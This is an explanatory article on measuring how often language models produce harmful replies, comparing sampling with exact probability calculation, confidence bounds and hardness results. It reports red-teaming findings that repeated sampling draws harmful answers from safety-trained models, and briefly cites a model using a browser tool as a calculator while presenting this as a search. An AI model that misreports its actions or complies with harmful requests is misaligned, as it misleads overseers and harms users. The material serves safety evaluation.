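# Guarantees about language model outputs: computing probabilities versus sampling replies

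## What is a model's output distribution, and what would a guarantee about it say?

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and a model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still comply occasionally. A guarantee about a model's outputs is a statement about how often such replies occur, together with a reason to believe it. For example, the statement could be that at most one in a million replies to a given prompt is harmful, or that at least one in a hundred is.

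Testers can support such a statement by sampling, which means drawing many replies and counting the harmful ones. If they have access to the probabilities the model computes, they can instead multiply and add those directly. Sampling is simple, but its results always depend partly on luck. Results from calculation can hold with certainty, although the number of possible replies is enormous. Which method gives the stronger guarantee depends largely on whether the tester wants to show that harm is common enough to worry about or rare enough to accept.

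### From tokens to whole replies

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often about three-quarters of an English word (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, including an end marker that finishes the reply. One run of the model, called a forward pass, takes the prompt and the reply so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws the end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

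The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

This product rule is exact. It does not assume that tokens are independent, because each factor takes the earlier tokens into account. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from the same rule in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, where they treat a model as a random process and borrow methods that physicists use for rare events. A tester who has the token probabilities can use the rule to calculate how likely a finished reply was, which the text alone does not show.

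The probability of a specific reply is usually tiny, even when each token is likely. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Harmful content can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one particular harmful text is a poor measure of the probability of harm in general. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single forward pass to compute, as a stand-in for a model's overall tendency. The paper notes that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions.

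All possible replies to a prompt form a generation tree. The root is the prompt with an empty reply, each node has one branch per possible next token, and each leaf is a complete reply. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the probabilities of all the leaves sum to 1. The model's output distribution for that prompt is the set of these probabilities under fixed decoding settings (the rules for choosing a token based on the token probabilities). The number of leaves grows exponentially with reply length, so the distribution is impractical to write out for a real model.

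### A model with five possible replies

In a toy example, the first token of a model's reply to a certain prompt is "No" with probability 0.90, "Well" with probability 0.09 or "Sure" with probability 0.01. The reply ends after "No", but "Well" and "Sure" are each followed by one more token, either "no" or "yes". The probability of "yes" is 0.01 after "Well" and 0.5 after "Sure". Only replies containing "yes" are harmful.

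| Reply | Calculation | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.9000 | harmless |
| Well no | 0.09 × 0.99 | 0.0891 | harmless |
| Well yes | 0.09 × 0.01 | 0.0009 | harmful |
| Sure no | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.0050 | harmless |
| Sure yes | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.0050 | harmful |

The last column comes from a judge, which is the rule, classifier or person that labels a reply harmful or harmless. The harm probability is the total probability of all replies the judge labels harmful. Here it is 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0059, or about one reply in 170. "Sure" is one-ninth as likely as "Well" as an opening, but it accounts for about 85 percent of the harm probability.

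Judges vary in practice. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a short list of forbidden terms in some experiments, but its definition also allows a trained classifier or a human moderator. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a fine-tuned grading model that scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Scores of 0.75 or more count as harmful. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a program that bounds these probabilities by searching the tree, accepts any deterministic judge that reads only the reply. Without determinism, the sum above would be undefined, because the judge could label "Sure yes" differently on different days.

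### Four kinds of result

The weakest result a test can produce is an example of harm. If someone draws "Sure yes" from the toy model, they learn that the probability of harm is above zero, but not how far above. Angell and colleagues produced many such examples by putting 313 harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0 percent of the requests yielded at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. Many requests that had looked safe therefore have a probability of harm above zero. The risk to a user who asks once may still be small, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 replies was harmful.

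A point estimate is a best guess at the harm probability, typically the fraction of sampled replies that are harmful. If 4 of 1,000 replies from the toy model are harmful, the estimate is 0.004. But the estimate alone doesn't indicate how large its error might be. A tester who draws only 100 replies from the toy model has a 55 percent chance of seeing no harmful replies and reporting an estimate of zero.

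Developers nonetheless often work with point estimates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting the misbehaviour in its replies. The forecasts differed from the rates later observed by a median factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many purposes. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for one behaviour (using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search) and an observed rate of 35.2. They trace most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, so a larger sample would not have removed it.

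A confidence bound adds a limit on sampling error. It comes from a procedure that gives a wrong bound at most a stated share of the time, such as 5 percent. For instance, after 100 harmless replies from the toy model, one standard calculation puts the harm probability below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound is correct here, but a tester could not tell this from the bound alone, because the 95 percent describes how often the procedure is right over many repetitions. The bound also covers only sampling error, so it would not have covered the mismatch of environments in OpenAI's forecast.

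A sound bound is certain to hold, given the computed probabilities and the judge. The tester who drew "Sure yes" can multiply 0.01 by 0.5 and state that the harm probability is at least 0.005, and no further draws can overturn this. Turning an example into a sound bound takes very little work, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

### Why a lower bound cannot show safety

A lower bound on the probability of harm shows that harm is at least that likely, and an upper bound shows that it is at most that likely. Readers of test results can easily miss this distinction, partly because "proven bound" sounds reassuring in either case.

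Suppose a developer will accept a harm probability of at most 0.001 for the toy prompt. The model fails, because the lower bound is 0.005. If the limit were 0.02 instead, the lower bound would not show that the model passes, because the other 0.995 of the distribution could all be harmful as far as the tester knows. Searching longer and finding only "Well yes" would raise the lower bound to 0.0059, but the tester still couldn't tell whether the model passes without accounting for the harmless replies too.

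To show that the model passes, the tester has to add up the probabilities of harmless replies. If the judge has labelled "No" and "Well no" harmless, those two replies account for 0.9891 of the probability, so harmful replies can account for at most 0.0109. This is a sound upper bound below 0.02, and the tester can obtain it without finding any harmful replies.

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the probabilities of any subset of harmful replies add up to a valid lower bound, however the tester found those replies. An upper bound is harder because it requires accounting for nearly all the probability. Nazeri and colleagues can therefore use an imperfect heuristic to choose which branches to explore, and their lower bounds stay sound even when the heuristic leads to poor choices. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose method bounds the probability from both sides, object that a one-sided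 bound like this can show that a model is unsafe "but never that it is safe".

One of Nazeri and colleagues' results shows how wide the gap between the lower and upper bounds can be. For a prompt about a hazardous substance, given to Phi-4 with one choice of settings, their search proved that the probability of harmful output was at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 33 trillion. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful and gave a confidence upper bound of 0.284. The true value could lie almost anywhere between the two. The lower bound proves that the model can produce the harmful content, but quoting it as the risk would be a serious mistake.

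A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply. This can be a sound bound or a confidence bound, and with a confidence bound the claim has the same error rate as the procedure that produced it. Some work instead bounds the probability of a safe reply, which can cause confusion. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when the upper bound on the probability of a safe reply falls below 0.9, which is equivalent to a lower bound above 0.1 on the probability of a harmful one.

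### What a claim has to fix

A harm probability is defined only for a particular set-up, which includes the model version. Chatterji and colleagues mention that ChatGPT has run on several different models, and that OpenAI occasionally updates both the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the system prompt (instructions that the model receives with every query). Either change gives a new output distribution, so a bound proved for the old one does not carry over.

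The claim must also specify either the exact prompt or a prompt distribution, which is a defined way of drawing prompts at random. The wording must be exact because paraphrasing a prompt can change the probabilities. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without adversarial intent, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude.

Decoding settings matter as much. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the toy model answers "No" every time and its harm probability is exactly zero, while the same weights give 0.0059 under ordinary sampling. A limit on reply length can also change the probability. If the toy model had to stop after one token, it could never reach "yes". Wadhwa and colleagues cap replies at 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task, and count a reply that hits the cap as complete, so their result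 doesn't cover anything the model would have written after the cap.

The last item is the judge, including any threshold. Lowering a graded judge's threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 can only add replies to the harmful set, so the harm probability either rises or stays the same. Williams and colleagues froze their grading instructions before making forecasts and used the same ones to grade real traffic after release. Otherwise, a difference between the forecast and the observed rate could have come from a change in the grading.

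### Why rare replies matter

A harm probability of one in a million is nearly negligible for one person asking one question, but not for a service that sends a billion replies a day. The expected number of harmful replies is the number of replies times the harm probability, which here is about 1,000 a day. A billion replies is a modest figure for a large service. Chatterji and colleagues count 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Usage has probably grown since, as they give 700 million weekly users for July 2025, and a BNN Bloomberg article from July 2026 is titled *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

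The harm probability that is multiplied by the number of queries has to be an average over all the prompts people actually send, most of which don't invite harmful replies. Multiplying the figure for one dangerous request by a service's whole traffic would greatly overstate the harm. The expected number of harmful replies also differs from the chance of at least one, which for n independent replies with harm probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The two are roughly equal only when n times p is small. Angell and colleagues treat them as roughly equal for a million queries at one in a million, but in that case the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent.

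Whether 1,000 harmful replies a day are a problem depends on the harm. Hardly anyone would object to mild rudeness. Jones and colleagues are concerned with harms where a single failure can be catastrophic, and for those what matters is the probability of at least one failure. They point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

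Much larger tests narrow this gap without closing it. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations for its simulated deployments and still does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At June 2025 traffic, a behaviour at that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day. A test of a million conversations has roughly a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. At the same traffic, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 260 times a day.

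## What can sampling prove, and how many samples does it take?

With the prompt, the decoding settings and the judge held constant, drawing a random reply is like tossing a biased coin. The reply is harmful with probability p, which is the harm probability, and harmless with probability 1 − p. A tester who draws n independent replies gets exactly k harmful ones with probability

P(k harmful replies) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

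where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. The tester knows n and k but not p, so the task is to work backwards from the count to the probability.

### From a count to an interval

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced the standard way to bound the probability p of a harmful reply from the number k of harmful replies in a sample. As p increases, a count of k or fewer becomes less likely. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a count falls to an accepted error rate, such as 5 percent. The lower bound is the value at which the chance of k or more harmful replies falls to the accepted error rate as p decreases. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows an error rate of 2.5 percent at each end.

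The toy model with five possible replies has a harm probability of 0.0059. If 4 of 1,000 sampled replies are harmful, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.0011 to 0.0102. It contains the true value, but its upper end is about nine times its lower end. The lower end is also well below the sound lower bound of 0.005 that a single "Sure yes" reply would provide.

Statisticians call the method exact because its error rate never exceeds the stated one, whatever the value of p. Some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The guarantee makes the intervals somewhat wider. Because counts are whole numbers, the method can rarely match the stated error rate precisely and usually errs less often. According to the same paper, the binomial formula is often an accurate description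 of a process and not just an approximation. It fits language models well, since the software draws each reply from a fixed distribution.

A simpler, common interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent samples roughly follow a bell curve. This interval works badly for rare harm. If none of the sampled replies is harmful, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, as if harm were impossible. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue against using this interval for language model tests in general, because such tests rarely have many independent samples. They found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also perform poorly. If every sampled reply is harmless, every resample is harmless too, so the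 bootstrap interval also contains only zero.

### When every reply is harmless

Tests of a well-behaved model often end with no harmful replies, and the calculation is then short. The probability of n harmless replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Doctors know it as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

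| Replies drawn, all harmless | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000010 |

So if all 10,000 sampled replies are harmless, the harm probability is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million harmless replies, and a bound ten times lower always takes ten times as many. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra replies. At 99.9 percent confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 6.9, so drawing 2.3 times as many replies makes the same bound 50 times less likely to be wrong.

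The value 3/n is an upper bound on p and a poor estimate of it. After 10,000 harmless replies, p could be 2 in 10,000 or one in a billion. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more frequent than it is.

Some testers get 3.7/n instead of 3/n because they use the two-sided interval, which allows an error rate of only 2.5 percent at the upper end. Nazeri and colleagues do this in the comparison that gave plain sampling an upper bound of 0.284. Their formula returns that value for n = 11, so a budget of 1,000 tokens covered only about eleven replies. Either version is valid if the tester picks it in advance. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, once broke this rule after a change to its algorithm. The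 change was reversed in 2007 because, for some values of p, the intervals contained p less than 95 percent of the time.

Three million replies are enough for a bound of one in a million only if none of them is harmful. A test that allows one harmful reply needs about 4.7 million, and a test that allows two needs 6.3 million. The test that allows none also fails many models whose true probability of a harmful reply is below the limit. If that probability is one in 3 million, a third of the limit, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in 3 million is only 37 percent. At one in 30 million, the chance is 90 percent.

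The same equation gives the number of replies a tester needs to sample to find harm. For the toy model, (1 − 0.0059)ⁿ drops below 0.05 at n = 507, so 507 replies give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Until the first one appears, the lower bound from sampling is zero. Nazeri and colleagues show an example in which the interval jumped when four harmful replies turned up during a test. An upper bound from sampling can therefore get worse as the test goes on, whereas a sound lower bound built by adding up the probabilities of harmful replies can only improve.

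### What the sample size does not depend on

The formulas don't depend on the length of the reply or the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, but 10,000 harmless samples from a model with that many possible replies give the same bound as 10,000 harmless samples from a model with only five. This is the main advantage of sampling over any method that has to work through the generation tree.

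Sampling also works without the token probabilities, so an outsider can test a model that is available only through a chat window. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, write that sampling is the only practical way to learn about the output distribution without further knowledge of it.

Sampling applies the judge only to finished replies, so any rule that can be checked on a finished reply works equally well. Methods that search the tree often need the rule to be prefix-closed, meaning that once the start of a reply breaks the rule, no continuation can fix it. "Never name this chemical" is prefix-closed, but "Always end with a warning" isn't, because a reply without a warning may still add one.

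The total computation does depend on reply length, because every token takes a forward pass. Three million replies of 500 tokens add up to 1.5 billion tokens, and the judge has to label every reply. That is affordable for a well-funded team. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) generated over 5 billion tokens for one set of experiments in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. But a bound of one in a billion would take 1.5 trillion tokens for a single prompt.

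### Conditions behind the 95 percent

A confidence bound holds only if the replies are independent, which means that each one starts from the bare prompt with fresh random numbers. If a bug reuses random seeds, so that 10,000 replies are really 100 different replies repeated 100 times, the correct bound is 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes checking the sampling process before analyzing any failures. The set-up must also stay the same throughout, or the test mixes replies from several distributions.

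Testers can also spoil a bound by looking at the results before deciding when to stop. Suppose a tester plans to draw 3 million replies to show that p is below one in a million, finds one harmful reply, and continues to 4.7 million in the hope of finding no more. Each of these two tests has an error rate of 5 percent on its own, but together they pass a model whose harm probability is exactly one in a million about 7.6 percent of the time, and every further extension raises that figure.

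Choosing prompts after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If 313 requests each have a harm probability of 3 in 10,000, and a tester draws 10,000 replies to each, about 16 of the requests will produce no harmful replies by luck. Reporting only those 16, each with its own 95 percent bound, would give a false impression of safety. A tester who wants one statement that covers all 313 requests can divide the 5 percent error rate by 313. The bound for a request with no harmful replies then rises from 3.0 to 8.7 in 10,000, a modest increase for covering every request.

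If the judge gives graded scores, the threshold for harm should also be fixed in advance. Scholten and colleagues offer a bound that covers every threshold at once, so the threshold can be chosen later, but this bound is much weaker for rare harm. If 1,024 replies all score below the threshold, it limits the probability of harm to 3.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with 0.29 percent for the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with a threshold chosen beforehand.

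### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five models and sampled about 15.7 million replies in total. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the models' probabilities unchanged. All five models are small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
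|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of replies per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy replies. Angell and colleagues report that with repeated sampling, Llama at first gives harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but this changes after 1,000 samples per request. A buyer who compares the two on a handful of replies could easily pick the one that gives harmful replies to more requests in heavy use.

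The right-hand column counts a request if even one reply is harmful, so it does not measure how likely a harmful reply is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise notes that its success rate over 100 repetitions does not estimate the probability that a single reply is harmful. If exactly one of 10,000 replies is harmful, the 95 percent interval for p runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

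Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63 percent of safe requests will have at least one reply flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples. Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. Only 59 percent of the flagged greedy replies were harmful, and only 54 percent were when the judge had flagged just one of many sampled replies. Correcting for this lowered most of their success rates over 50 samples only slightly, because most successful runs contained several flagged replies. Angell and colleagues use a stricter threshold, so these error rates do not apply directly to their results, but some requests may be in their right-hand column because of a single false alarm.

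Larger counts give tighter intervals. For 10 harmful replies in 10,000, the estimate is 0.001 and the 95 percent interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.84 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote, where a misprint puts the upper end at 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, below the estimate.) The interval is narrow in absolute terms, but it runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend judging precision relative to the estimate when events are rare. An error of 0.001 is trivial if p is 0.3, but it is ten times p if p is 0.0001.

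The relative precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of harmful replies in the sample, and getting within 10 percent of the true value takes nearly 400 of them. That requires about 65,000 draws for the toy model and nearly 400 million for a harm probability of one in a million. The second figure is over a hundred times the number of draws needed to establish an upper bound at that level. Angell and colleagues developed a reweighting method largely to avoid drawing so many samples.

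### The case against judging a model by one reply

Tests of jailbreaks often take a single reply per prompt, while Angell and colleagues note that other safety tests typically take hundreds. Three hundred harmless random replies give an upper bound of 1 percent on the probability of a harmful reply. One harmless random reply gives an upper bound of 95 percent, which is almost no information. A greedy reply is not a random draw, and repeating it produces the same text, so it gives no bound for users who receive random replies.

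Scholten and colleagues looked for cases in which greedy replies were misleading. One was unlearning, training intended to remove specific knowledge from a model. They questioned a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy replies suggested that the knowledge was gone, but its random replies still included correct answers. For 38 percent of the questions, the confidence upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10 percent. An upper bound can be high just because the sample is small, so the correct answers are better evidence of a leak. On another unlearning test, they found that pairs of methods with identical greedy scores on a question had substantially different distributions of 1,024 random replies.

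Beyer and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, extended the argument to harmful requests. They put 100 requests from a public test set to several models, at first without any attack. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 12 percent of the requests with one reply each. The share with at least one harmful reply rose to 31 percent with 10 replies, 56 percent with 100 and 71 percent with 1,000. For a version of Llama 2 with additional safety training, the share rose from 1 percent with one reply to 9 percent with 1,000. The ranking of models again depended on the number of replies. Under one automated attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one reply per prompt (25 percent harmful against 32 percent) but less safe with 50 (73 percent against 65 percent).

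The two papers disagree on whether greedy replies tend to understate a model's average harmfulness. Scholten and colleagues report that, for all three models they tested on harmful requests, random replies were more toxic on average than greedy ones. Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference across their experiments: 16.4 percent of greedy replies were harmful, against 14.1 percent of single random replies. The second study was larger and more varied, so it is probably the better guide to the average. Repeated sampling is worthwhile either way, because even a perfectly representative single reply would reveal very little about rare harm.

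*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* concludes that tests with three or fewer replies underestimate the risk of failure. The fraction of harmful replies in a random sample is correct on average for any sample size, but when the sample is small, most testers can still get an estimate that is too low. With three replies from the toy model, about 98 percent of testers would see no harm and estimate the risk as zero. The other 2 percent would report at least 33 percent, more than 50 times the true value.

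## When can the harm probability be computed exactly?

A tester who can read the token probabilities can compute the exact harm probability by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful replies. For the toy model, this takes two multiplications and one addition. For a real model, it is practical only if the replies are very short or the harmful ones are few and known in advance.

### Replies that take one forward pass

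Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that returns next-token probabilities for every position in its input. A tester can therefore score a finished reply by appending it to the prompt, running the model once and reading off every factor in the product rule. But generating a 500-token reply takes 500 runs in sequence. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) timed both operations on Llama and Gemma models in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* and found that generating becomes much slower than scoring as the text grows.

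The harm probability is easiest to compute exactly when the reply is a single token, as it can be for a yes-or-no question. One forward pass then gives the probability of every possible reply, and the tester adds the probabilities of the tokens that the judge labels harmful. Computing the probabilities of a list of 1,000 longer replies takes 1,000 passes. The probabilities of the harmful replies on the list add up to the exact harm probability if the list contains every harmful reply, and to a lower bound otherwise. Both methods require the answer to come directly after the prompt. If the model writes hidden reasoning first, the probability of "yes" becomes a sum over every possible reasoning text.

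The computation required rises steeply when the event is even a few tokens ahead. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) works out how much computation direct summation takes for several such questions. Computing the probability that a certain token comes first takes one pass. For the second position, it takes one pass for every possible first token, or 150,000 passes with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. For the third, it takes about 22.5 billion passes.

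### Memorised text as a test case

These calculations are well developed in research on memorisation. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. In a common test, researchers use the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with the probability that the model generates the exact continuation, which requires no extra computation.

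In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the model Pythia 12B has a 16.2 percent chance of producing the exact 50-token continuation of a passage when it draws each token from the 40 most probable ones. Greedy decoding fails to produce it because the correct token ranks second at the 37th position. The correct token ranks first at the other 49 positions, but after the wrong choice the greedy text drifts away from the passage. A user who repeats the sampled prompt would need about six attempts on average to get the continuation, and 17 attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once. Hayes and colleagues checked this kind of calculation by generating 1,000 replies for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

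Calculation can also determine probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of passages from books with those of similar text that the model could not have seen, to find out how high a probability must be to indicate memorisation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for 50-token continuations ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Computing a probability of 10⁻²⁷ takes one forward pass, whereas seeing the text once by sampling would take about 10²⁷ replies. The researchers call a passage extractable only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts, so they do not treat text with such low probabilities as a practical leak.

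Hayes and colleagues suggest using the same calculation for harmful text. But the calculation becomes much harder if small variations in wording also count. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied the total probability of all continuations within a few token edits of the original. The table shows how many continuations a tester would have to score for a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, counting only substitutions.

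| Substitutions allowed | Continuations to score |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| up to 1 | 1.6 million |
| up to 2 | 1.25 trillion |
| up to 5 | 7 × 10²⁸ |

Insertions and deletions make the sets larger still. Most of these texts have almost no probability, but a few variations can add more probability than the original text has. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact text with probability 0.143. The greedy continuation, which differs slightly, has probability 0.148, and a third version has 0.067. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues searched for more versions within five edits and found a total probability of at least 0.716, five times that of the exact text.

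They also counted passages from the book that Llama 2 70B reproduces with a probability of at least 0.001, a threshold taken from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Including near-copies added 1,606 passages whose exact wording fell below the threshold. For 1,289 of these, the exact wording had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most probable. One such passage differed from the model's version only in a space after a dash, and its near-copies had a probability of 0.777.

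These totals are lower bounds, since the search covered only part of the tree. Sampling would take about 100,000 replies per passage to reliably estimate a probability near 0.001. Harmful replies are harder to search for than near-copies, because near-copies are all close to one known text, while two harmful replies to the same prompt may share hardly any tokens.

### How many replies carry most of the probability?

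With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens and about 10²⁵⁸⁸ sequences of 500 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute the harm probability exactly in general. They also note that the number of sequences does not depend on the model's parameters, so using a smaller model only reduces the computation needed for each forward pass.

Almost all of these sequences are gibberish. Boyd and colleagues point out that models commonly concentrate most of their probability on a small part of the space. A standard argument from information theory gives a rough estimate of its size. The argument uses the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11 has about half a bit. If the average is H bits per token, a typical reply of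 L tokens has a probability of about 2^(−H × L), so roughly 2^(H × L) such replies make up most of the total probability.

At H = 0.5 bits per token, the count is 65,536 replies for a length of 32 tokens, which a tester could list, but about 2 × 10⁷⁵ for 500 tokens, which is far too many. The value 0.5 is only illustrative. The true value depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, and at one bit per token the count for 32 tokens rises to 4.3 billion. The argument also assumes that replies have a fixed length and are long enough for likely and unlikely tokens to average out, so that most replies have roughly similar probabilities.

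An artificial model shows how rough the estimate is. Suppose that each of 32 tokens is an independent choice between two options with probabilities 0.89 and 0.11. There are 4.3 billion possible replies, and H is 0.5. If a tester lists the replies from the most probable downwards, the list has to be this long:

| Share of the probability covered | Replies on the list |
|---|---|
| 74% | 65,536 |
| 99% | 12 million |
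| all but one in a million | 1.1 billion |

In this model, a sound upper bound of one in a million on the harm probability requires checking more than a quarter of all possible replies (last row). Even if the 65,536 most probable replies were all harmless, the harm probability could still be as high as 26 percent.

### Proofs that no general shortcut exists

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be easy to compute. For example, a short formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁶⁵. To argue that no similar shortcut exists for language models, researchers prove that such a shortcut would also solve problems that have no known efficient method. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to decide efficiently whether any given logical formula has a solution. It is #P-hard if such a method could be used to count the solutions efficiently.

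Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, give a short proof. They take a formula with m variables, each true or false, and construct a model that works as follows:

1. The model writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they form a random assignment of true and false to the variables.
2. The model checks the assignment against the formula, which is quick. If the assignment is a solution, the reply ends there.
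3. If it is not a solution, the model adds one more token, chosen at random from two options, and then ends the reply.

The probability that the reply ends right after the m tokens is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. For the formula "A or B", three of the four assignments are solutions, so the probability is 3/4. Anyone who could compute this probability efficiently for every such model could also efficiently count the solutions of any formula, so the problem is #P-hard. The event depends only on the reply's length, so the difficulty doesn't come from a complicated judge. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives a more everyday example, in which computing the exact probability that a sentence ends in "dog" requires a sum over all the sentences that end that way.

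Finding the single most probable reply is hard too. In the same construction, the extra token splits each failed assignment into two replies, each half as probable as a solution. The most probable reply is therefore a solution whenever one exists, so finding it is NP-hard. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for all recurrent networks, an older type of language model, if the text may be arbitrarily long. With a reasonable limit on length, the problem is NP-complete, and even close approximations are hard to find.

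Sampling is still useful, since about 10,000 draws from Pachet and Roy's model are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01. Tiny probabilities are harder to estimate. A formula with 100 variables and one solution gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a formula with no solution gives zero. A method that always got within a factor of two of the true value would distinguish these cases and so decide whether a solution exists. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) also describes such probabilities as often provably hard even to approximate.

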